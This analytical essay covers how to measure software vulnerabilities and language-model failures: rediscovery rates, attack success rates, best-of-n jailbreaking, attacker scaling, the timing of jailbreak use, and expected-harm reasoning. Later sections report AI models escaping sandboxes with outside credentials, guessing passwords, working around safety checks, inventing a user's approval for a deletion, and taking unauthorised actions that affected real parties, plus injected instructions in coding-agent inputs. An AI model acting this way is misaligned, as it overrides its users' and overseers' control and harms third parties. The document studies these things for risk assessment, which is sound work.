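In 2014, the security researcher Bruce Schneier asked whether vulnerabilities in software are sparse or dense. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, explains why the answer matters. Fixing one vulnerability is a real improvement if a program has six, but it makes no detectable difference if the program has six thousand, and the effort would then be better spent elsewhere. Geer mentions one alternative, which is to release new versions so quickly that attackers can't keep up.

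*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the RAND Corporation, reports that Schneier thought vulnerabilities were plentiful, while Geer thought they were sparse enough for the US government to corner the market by buying them.

One way to test this is to see whether vulnerabilities become harder to find as people remove them. Geer borrows a method from biologists, who catch and remove frogs from a pond in two hunts of equal length. If each hunt catches the same fraction of the frogs present, and the two hunts catch *n₁* and *n₂* frogs, the pond originally held

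$$\frac{n_1^2}{n_1 - n_2}$$

With catches of 78 and 57, this comes to about 290 frogs. If the second catch were also 78, the formula would divide by zero, which suggests that there are too many frogs for the hunts to noticeably reduce their number.

Rescorla looked for such a decline in public records for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. None showed a clear downward trend in the number of vulnerabilities found per quarter. Rescorla concluded that the rate of discovery might be constant over long periods, in which case finding and fixing vulnerabilities might not be making the programs noticeably safer.

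Ozment objected that these records often gave the wrong dates, and used the source code of the operating system OpenBSD to work out when each vulnerability had entered the program. People had found 39 vulnerabilities in version 2.2 over 30 months. Two of the 17 statistical models Ozment tried fitted the data, and gave estimates of about 4 and 11 remaining vulnerabilities, which would mean that few were left. Ozment cautioned that models with no decline in the rate of discovery might also fit. A later study by Ozment and Stuart Schechter, with more data, found that the decline was slower and started later.

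Neither Rescorla nor Ozment could correct for how many people were searching. If twice as many people search while the number of vulnerabilities halves, the rate of discovery stays the same, so the vulnerabilities don't appear to be running out even though they are.

Whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense also depends on the searcher's budget. If a program has 100 flaws and a search with the attacker's budget has a 1% chance of finding each one, a developer with the same budget finds about one, so the flaws seem dense. A developer with 500 times that budget can find and patch about 99. Cheaper automated searches could therefore make patching worthwhile for programs where it once seemed hopeless, if developers use them before attackers do.

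### How often do two people find the same vulnerability?

Fixing a vulnerability protects users from attackers only if attackers would otherwise have found it. Rescorla assumed this was unlikely because different people would search different parts of a program. When a reader objected on a mailing list that people's finds are strongly correlated, Rescorla replied that the question needed more study.

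Three studies have since measured how often people independently find the same vulnerability. Ozment checked which vulnerabilities Microsoft had credited to more than one person, and confirmed that at least two of them had worked independently. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted duplicate reports of serious vulnerabilities in four open-source projects. Ablon and Bogart obtained data on 207 exploits (programs that take advantage of vulnerabilities) from a private group that had kept most of them secret, and checked which of the underlying vulnerabilities had become public.

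| Study | Vulnerabilities | Share that someone else also found |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 in Microsoft products | 7.7% |
| Herr and colleagues | 1,798 in Chrome | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | 472 in Firefox | 14.0% |
| Herr and colleagues | 352 in Android | 21.9% |
| Herr and colleagues | 57 in OpenSSL | 3.5% |
| Ablon and Bogart | 207 private exploits | 5.8% in a typical year |

The first five figures are probably too low. People have little reason to report a vulnerability after it becomes public, so these studies mostly counted second discoveries made while developers were still preparing a fix. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the recorded second discoveries came within a month of the first report. Records can also omit second discoveries. Two groups independently found Heartbleed, a severe vulnerability in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records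 credit only one of them.

The RAND figure of 5.8% a year also seems low compared with the study's survival times. Ablon and Bogart estimate that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before someone else discovers and discloses the vulnerability. Half last less than 5.1 years, and a quarter less than 18 months. If others found the vulnerabilities at a constant rate, an average of 6.9 years would mean about 13% a year.

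Two differences in method probably explain much of this gap. The survival estimate excludes exploits whose status was unknown and those that stopped working because developers had rewritten the code. The yearly figure appears to count them in the total, which lowers the percentage. The yearly figure is also a median over many one-year periods, so a few years with many discoveries barely affect it. When Ablon and Bogart used 30-day periods, the median was zero, even though others had found some of the vulnerabilities.

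Herr and colleagues attribute their disagreement with RAND mainly to the kinds of vulnerability studied. The private group chose vulnerabilities that would be useful in operations, while anyone could report a flaw in Chrome. Both explanations may be partly right, but a yearly rate of about 13% for the RAND data would make the disagreement much smaller.

A difference of a few percentage points matters when there are many vulnerabilities. Android had 287 serious ones on record in 2016. If others independently find 6% of them, attackers might also know about 17, compared with 63 if the rate is 21.9%.

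Under Rescorla's formula, a 13% chance of rediscovery would justify reporting a vulnerability only if secret attacks did at least 6.7 times as much harm as public ones. But the formula should use the chance that attackers will *ever* find the vulnerability, which is higher than the chance that they will find it within a year or before a fix. In the RAND data, outsiders had found 75 of the 207 vulnerabilities, or 36%, by the end of the study, and many of the others could still be found. With a 36% chance, secret attacks would need to do only 1.8 times as much harm as public ones.

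Two groups may find few of the same vulnerabilities even if vulnerabilities aren't dense. Ablon and Bogart note that the vulnerabilities could be very hard to find, or that private groups and public bug hunters may look for different kinds with different methods. If their searches differ in this way, a capture–recapture estimate would be too high, because each group's list would be a poor sample of what the other could find.

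People who use the same tools tend to find the same flaws, which is one of Ozment's explanations for rediscovery. The repeated AI searches in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* also found many of the same vulnerabilities, although two runs of one search are less independent than two rival groups would be. If attackers and developers come to rely on the same few models, rediscovery could become much more common than it was among human researchers before 2017, and each fix would then be more likely to stop an attack.

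### What does an attack success rate measure?

Developers usually summarise red-teaming of a language model with an *attack success rate*. This is normally the share of harmful goals that the attacker achieved, not the share of attempts that worked. It isn't a count of flaws, because one flaw could let an attacker achieve every goal.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity, which depends on the goals, the attacker's resources, the rule for combining attempts and the definition of success. As an example, they cite a study by Huang and colleagues that reported success rates of 89% for a new method and 31% for an older one against the same model. The researchers generated 392 answers to each request with the new method and scored the most promising one, but scored only a single answer with the older method. If a request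 has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer on each try, it has a 98% chance of getting at least one in 392 tries, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

Repeating a request can work about as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 undisguised requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times, and 83% of the requests got at least one answer judged harmful. An earlier study reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods against the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable.

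Two models with the same average failure probability can also differ greatly in how well they resist a persistent attacker. Suppose one model always gives harmful answers to 20 of 100 harmful requests and never to the rest, while another gives them 20% of the time on every request. After 49 tries per request, the attacker has succeeded on 20 requests with the first model and almost certainly on all 100 with the second. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they made Llama 2's choice of words more random. The success rate with one try per request stayed near 20% except at the highest randomness settings, but the success rate with 49 tries rose.

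The list of goals can also inflate a success rate. The 160 requests were supposed to violate AI companies' rules, but one of them asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests in the political activities category.

Judging errors can make equally safe models look different. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate is on average

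$$\text{TPR}\times\alpha + \text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose the true success rate of attacks is 50% on each of two models. If the judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and flags 16% of its harmless ones, the measured success rate is 46%. If the figures for the second model are 90% and 30%, the measured rate is 60%. The judge is right about 80% of the answers in both cases, so checking its overall accuracy would not reveal that its errors caused the difference.

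### Stronger attackers

Attacks on a model can succeed more often after its release, even if the model stays the same, because attackers improve. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings. The attackers, open models whose safeguards the researchers had removed, used four methods that imitate human red-teamers. An attack counted as successful if any of up to 25 attempts at a goal worked.

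The attackers' average success rate rose almost linearly with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Against a given target, success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that human red-teamers will become less effective as models improve, and that better open models will put existing systems at greater risk.

Suppose a model has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 1% chance of finding each one. The attacker then has a 63% chance of breaking the model. For a stronger attacker with a 5% chance of finding each flaw, that rises to 99.4%. A red team's failure to break a model therefore provides evidence only about attackers of similar ability.

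Newer models may resist attacks because they are more capable or because they have had more safety training, and the study can't fully separate these causes. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their test scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that heavy safety training can protect a model against stronger attackers. If so, a capable model with little safety training might be easy to break.

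### Do attackers hold back their best methods?

Even a test against every known attack would miss the ones that attackers are keeping secret. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that attackers have a reason to wait, because the same jailbreak may be worth more when it works on a more capable model.

The argument uses a simple calculation. Suppose a jailbreak has a half-life of *h* months, so its chance of still working halves every *h* months. Suppose also that its value grows by one unit every τ months, the time it takes for AI capabilities to double. If using the jailbreak now is worth one unit, the expected value of waiting Δ months is

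$$2^{-\Delta/h}\left(1+\frac{\Delta}{\tau}\right)$$

The jailbreak's expected value is highest if the attacker waits *h*/ln 2 − τ months, or uses it immediately if that number is negative. The article takes τ to be 4.3 months, based on estimates by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. With a half-life of a year, the attacker should wait about 13 months. The jailbreak would then have a 47% chance of still working but would be worth four times as much, so waiting nearly doubles its expected value. With a half-life below three months, the attacker should use it immediately.

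The half-life of an undisclosed jailbreak therefore matters most, but the article has no data on it. It mentions RAND's estimate that half of software exploits last at least five years, but a jailbreak may not last nearly as long. Developers often retrain their models, and a new model that makes a jailbreak more valuable may also stop it from working.

The calculation also assumes that an attacker can use a jailbreak only once. If using the jailbreak doesn't reveal it, the attacker can profit from it both now and later. None of the exploit developers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed believed that a customer's use of an exploit had led to its discovery, although they seldom knew how customers used the exploits. Attackers on a hosted language model probably run a greater risk of discovery, because the model's developer can see every query.

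An impatient attacker would also use a jailbreak sooner. If each year of delay halves a payoff's value to the attacker, a jailbreak with a one-year half-life is worth saving for only about four months. An attacker who can easily find new methods has even less reason to save old ones.

It seems plausible that some well-funded groups are holding jailbreaks back, as others do with software exploits, but the article offers no evidence of how many do. Developers can't estimate how common this is from the attacks they have seen, because attackers choose which ones to reveal. Developers could test each newly discovered attack on their older models. If it works on those too, someone could have used it earlier, but the test wouldn't show whether the attackers had been saving it or had just found it.

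## Which decisions call for a count, a probability or a measure of harm?

Whether to release a system depends mainly on how much harm it is likely to do. A failure probability is enough to make that decision only if all failures are about equally harmful. A flaw count is more useful for planning repairs. The table shows what matters most for four common decisions.

| Decision | What it mainly depends on |
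|---|---|
| Whether to release | Expected harm, and the chance of any irreversible failure |
| Whether to pay for more testing | How much harm one more test would prevent |
| How many repair staff to plan for | How many different flaws will come to light |
| Whether to withdraw a system | Expected harm while developers prepare a fix |

### Whether to release

How safe a critical system has to be depends on what risk society will accept, as Littlewood points out, and that involves weighing benefits against costs. For *n* queries, the expected harm is

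$$H = n\sum_i t_i s_i$$

where *tᵢ* is the trigger rate of flaw *i* and *sᵢ* is its severity.

Suppose a model makes a minor mistake, which causes 1 unit of harm, in one query in 1,000, and a disastrous mistake, which causes 10 million units, in one query in 100 million. Minor mistakes then cause an average of 0.001 units of harm per query, and disastrous ones cause 0.1. Disastrous mistakes cause 99% of the harm even though they make up only 0.001% of the failures.

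A test of 10,000 queries would reveal about ten minor mistakes and would have only a one in 10,000 chance of revealing a disaster. If it revealed none, the average harm in the test would be about 0.001 units per query, roughly 100 times too low. By the rule of three, the test would show only that disasters affect fewer than 3 queries in 10,000, which would still allow up to 3,000 units of harm per query. Testers would need 30 billion queries without a disaster to show that disasters do no more harm per query than minor mistakes.

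It may be easier to limit the severity. If the disaster is a mistaken payment, capping the loss at 10,000 units would lower the expected harm from disasters to 0.0001 units per query without changing how often the model fails.

A more capable model can fail less often and still be more dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the model as the company's best aligned so far, but also as the one with the greatest alignment risk. Misaligned actions, which go against what the developers intended, were rarer than in earlier models but could do more harm because the model was more capable.

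### When a failure can't be undone

Suppose a company has reserves of 5 million units and expects to answer 10 million queries. If it uses a model whose small mistakes cost an average of 0.1 units per query, it will lose about 1 million units. A model whose only failure is a disaster that costs 10 million units and happens on average once in 100 million queries has the same expected loss, but it gives the company a 9.5% chance of going bankrupt.

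Expected harm would be a good guide if the company could survive many such disasters, because the losses would average out, but it is a poor one if the first disaster ends the company or kills people. Developers can therefore set a separate limit on the chance of any irreversible failure over the whole period of use. For that chance to stay below 1% over 10 million queries, the model must cause such a failure in fewer than about one query in a billion.

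In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive unknown misalignment is very unlikely to exist. It also assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

### Whether to pay for more testing

One more random test query has a chance *tᵢ* of revealing unseen flaw *i*, and fixing that flaw would lower the failure probability by *tᵢ*. If developers fix whatever they find and the flaws don't overlap, the expected reduction from one more test query is therefore

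$$\sum_{\text{unseen } i} t_i^2$$

Suppose one model has 4 unseen flaws, each triggered by one query in 10,000, and a second has 4,000, each triggered by one query in 10 million. Both have an unseen mass of 4 in 10,000, so the next test query is equally likely to reveal a new flaw in either. But fixing any flaw it reveals lowers the failure probability by an average of 4 in 100 million for the first model and only 4 in 100 billion for the second.

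If each model answers a million queries a day for a year, the next test query prevents about 15 failures in the model with 4 flaws and 0.015 in the model with 4,000. At $1 to run the query and check the answer, the query is worth running on the first model if each failure does more than about 7 cents of harm, but on the second only if each failure does more than about $68 of harm.

Statisticians call sums like this one *higher-order missing masses*. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) examines how well they can be estimated. A simple estimate uses *f₂*, the number of flaws that turned up exactly twice. Two queries both trigger flaw *i* with probability *tᵢ*², and *N* queries contain about *N*²/2 pairs, so the estimate is 2*f₂*/*N*². With two such flaws in 10,000 queries, the estimate is 4 in 100 million, which equals the sum for the model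 with 4 flaws. It is rough, since a third such flaw would raise it by half. In the model with 4,000 flaws, a test of this size would almost certainly find no flaw twice.

Multiplying each *tᵢ*² by the severity gives the harm prevented instead of the number of failures prevented. Suppose that in the release example one undiscovered flaw causes all the minor mistakes and another causes all the disasters. On average, one more random test query would prevent a millionth of a unit of harm per future query from minor mistakes, but only a billionth from disasters. Random testing therefore reduces the harm from minor mistakes 1,000 times as much, even though disasters do 100 times more harm. Testers would do better to search for disasters deliberately, for example by red-teaming.

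### How many repair staff to plan for

A flaw that causes 10,000 failures may need only one repair, so the amount of repair work depends more on the number of flaws than on the number of failures. Model A fails 300 times a day but has only 3 flaws, and its developers would probably discover all of them on the first day and have nothing more to repair. Model B has 3,000 flaws and fails 3 times a day, so at first nearly every failure would reveal a new flaw.

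The expected number of flaws that cause at least one failure in *n* queries is

$$\sum_i \left(1-e^{-t_i n}\right)$$

For model B, whose flaws each trigger once in a billion queries, this comes to about 920 in the first year. If developers notice every failure and each repair takes two working days, they would need about eight full-time engineers.

The total number of flaws can also mislead. If model B had another million flaws that each trigger once in a million billion queries, its flaw count would rise more than 300-fold, but the developers would expect less than one extra repair a year.

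The workload also depends on who is searching. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead, who says that successive Claude models have left fewer and subtler bugs to find in Mozilla's Firefox browser, but that Mythos 5.2 still scored roughly twice as high as Mythos 5.1 on measures of vulnerability discovery. A developer who planned repairs based on what the older model found might have needed more staff, even though the program had not become worse.

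### How a flaw count can limit lifetime accidents

If developers fix flaws as they cause failures, the number of flaws also limits the total number of failures over a product's lifetime. *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* (Bishop, 2013) uses this limit to argue that aircraft software can be safer than tests alone can show. Tests might show that a critical system fails less than once in 10,000 hours. With 100 such systems on each aircraft and 50 million flight hours a year, that rate would allow 500,000 fatal accidents a year. Airliners actually had about 40 accidents a year from all causes.

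Bishop assumes that each failure gives engineers a chance *p*_fix of diagnosing the flaw and repairing it correctly. If the chance is 50%, half of all flaws cause one failure, a quarter cause two, and so on. The average number of failures per flaw is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k\,p_{fix}(1-p_{fix})^{k-1} = \frac{1}{p_{fix}}$$

With *N* dangerous flaws, the expected number of failures is at most *N*/*p*_fix. If each failure has a chance *p*_acc of causing an accident, the expected number of accidents is at most

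$$\frac{N\,p_{acc}}{p_{fix}}$$

The trigger rates don't appear in this limit because they affect when failures happen, not how many it takes to fix a flaw. The *N*/(e*t*) limit instead applies to the failure probability after a given amount of use.

In Bishop's example, an aircraft system has one dangerous flaw. Engineers have a 10% chance of fixing it after each failure, and backup systems and pilots prevent an accident in 999 of every 1,000 failures. The expected total over the life of the fleet is therefore at most 10 failures and 0.01 accidents, however large the fleet becomes.

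This assumes that the airlines ground the fleet while engineers work on each fix. If the aircraft keep flying, the total depends on how often the system fails and how quickly the fleet grows. Bishop supposes that the system fails once in 10,000 hours, the manufacturer sells ten units a month, and each is in use 60% of the time. If each fix takes three months, the limits rise to 21 failures and 0.021 accidents.

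Bishop divides the 0.021 accidents by 16 million hours of use over five years and gets an average of at most 1.3 accidents per billion hours. The number of hours seems to be about double what it should be, because the fleet would grow from zero to 600 units, averaging 300, and run for about 7.9 million hours. The average accident rate should therefore be at most about 2.7 per billion hours, which is still far below the limit of 100 per billion hours that applies if engineers never fix the flaw.

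A language model can cause many more failures while developers work on a fix. Suppose a service answers a million queries a day and has a flaw that triggers once in 10,000 queries. If each failure gives developers a 10% chance of fixing the flaw, they would need an average of 10 failures, which would occur in about two and a half hours. If the fix then took a week, the model would fail about 700 more times. Retraining could also add new flaws, which Bishop's calculation does not allow for.

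Many failures of a language model also go unreported, which lowers *p*_fix. Bishop points out that a tenfold improvement in diagnosis reduces expected accidents as much as a tenfold reduction in flaws. For aircraft, sending more data to the flight recorder might be cheaper than searching for the last few flaws. Better monitoring might have a similar benefit for a language model.

### When the first accident is one too many

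Bishop's argument depends on failures that do no harm but alert engineers to the flaw. In the aircraft example, one failure in 1,000 causes an accident, and engineers need only about 10 failures to fix the flaw. If one failure in ten caused an accident instead, the limit would be one accident, and there would be about a 53% chance of at least one before engineers fixed the flaw. If every failure caused an accident, even a perfect repair after the first failure would not prevent the first accident.

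For failures like these, the relevant quantity is the chance that an accident ever happens, so a limit on the lifetime total is not enough. Developers have to reduce that chance before release or by adding safeguards that prevent a failure from becoming an accident.

Bishop acknowledges that early users could face a higher risk than later ones, and that regulators do not currently accept this kind of argument. Bishop suggests using the argument to support a claim that the critical software has no dangerous flaws. In the example, even if that claim were wrong, there would still be a 98% chance of no accident.

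### Whether to withdraw a system

When developers discover a serious flaw in a system already in use, they can compare the harm the flaw would do before they fix it with the benefits users would lose if the developers withdrew the system. In the example of the language model that fails another 700 times during a week-long fix, suppose the service is worth 10,000 units a day to its users. They would lose 70,000 units if it were withdrawn for the week, so withdrawing it is worthwhile only if each failure does more than 100 units of harm.

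The average harm over the system's lifetime could be misleading here. It might be low because developers will eventually fix the flaw, even though the harm this week is very high. The number of remaining flaws could also be misleading, because one severe flaw can be reason enough to withdraw a system. If attackers learn about the flaw, its past trigger rate is no longer a useful forecast of how often it will be triggered.

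Restricting what a system can do may be enough. In AISI's security test of Claude Mythos 5, the model's unauthorised actions affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was standard in its security tests at the time but no longer is. Testing without internet access prevents this kind of harm, whatever its true rate.

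### What developers publish

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a *system card*, a report on its abilities and risks. Anthropic's recent cards contain many failure rates, but the company uses them mostly to compare models. It describes the risk of catastrophe in words. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in security tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, also rates the risk as low.

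Without a number, readers can't tell how much the risk changed or whether it is acceptable. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk is low for the newest models, but criticises how much Anthropic's risk categories rely on judgement. On biological weapons, Mowshowitz asks what test result would have put the model in a higher category. Some judgement is unavoidable for disasters that nobody has observed, but stating that result in advance would make the decision easier to check.

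Anthropic also ran about 4,100 automated audit sessions to look for bad behaviour by Mythos 5.1. It cautions that many of the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on which scenarios it chose. It adds that no feasible number of sessions could measure some very rare behaviours well. By the rule of three, even a behaviour that never appeared in 4,100 independent sessions could occur in up to about one session in 1,400.

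Some of the published rates measure different things about the same test. The security company Gray Swan built an automated attacker that hides malicious instructions in material a coding agent reads, and gave it 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5 with reasoning turned on, a strengthened version of the attacker succeeded in 91% of attempts. An extra safeguard reduced that to 18%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. The safeguard would help considerably against someone who attacks once, but much less against someone who can try 200 times. Anthropic considers this attacker stronger than those it expects in real use.

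The closest figure to a probability of failure during use comes from Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Fable 5.1. Anthropic found the model working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. In one case, the model invented a user's approval to delete something. At a million responses a day, a rate just below 0.01% would mean almost 100 cases a day. The rate for customers could be different, because the monitored responses also included tests and automatic monitoring may miss some cases.

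In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 had used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of test scenarios. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an AI agent can reach. According to Pogorelec, the figure was 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

The test was probably Siren, from *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026). Siren gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and places something useful outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to behave in misaligned ways far less often. If the 3.1% comes from this test, counting every case in which a model reached outside would give a rate several times higher.

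The 3.1% is the share of scenarios in which the model used outside credentials or files, not the number of flaws it has. If there were 1,000 scenarios, that would be 31 cases. All 31 might come from a single tendency, such as using any password it finds, or from several unrelated ones.

It isn't the probability that the model fails in use either, because the testers chose scenarios that would tempt the model. If the model fails as often on similarly tempting real tasks as it did in the test, and never fails on other tasks, it would fail about 3 times per million tasks when one task in 10,000 is that tempting, and about 310 times per million when one in 100 is.

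Another result for Mythos 5.1 shows how much the choice of scenarios matters. When testers gave it computer tasks with a login screen but no password, it tried to guess the login details every time. A separate check for clear misuse of credentials flagged only 0.43% of attempts across all its training tasks, and none on a fixed set of older training tasks. The tests used different definitions of misuse, but part of the gap probably exists because most tasks don't include a locked login screen.

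Rates like these are more useful for comparing models on the same scenarios. The fall from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 is too large to be chance, unless there were very few scenarios. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% could easily be chance if there were 1,000 scenarios per model. To estimate expected harm from these rates, developers would also need to know how often similar situations arise in real use and how much harm each failure does.
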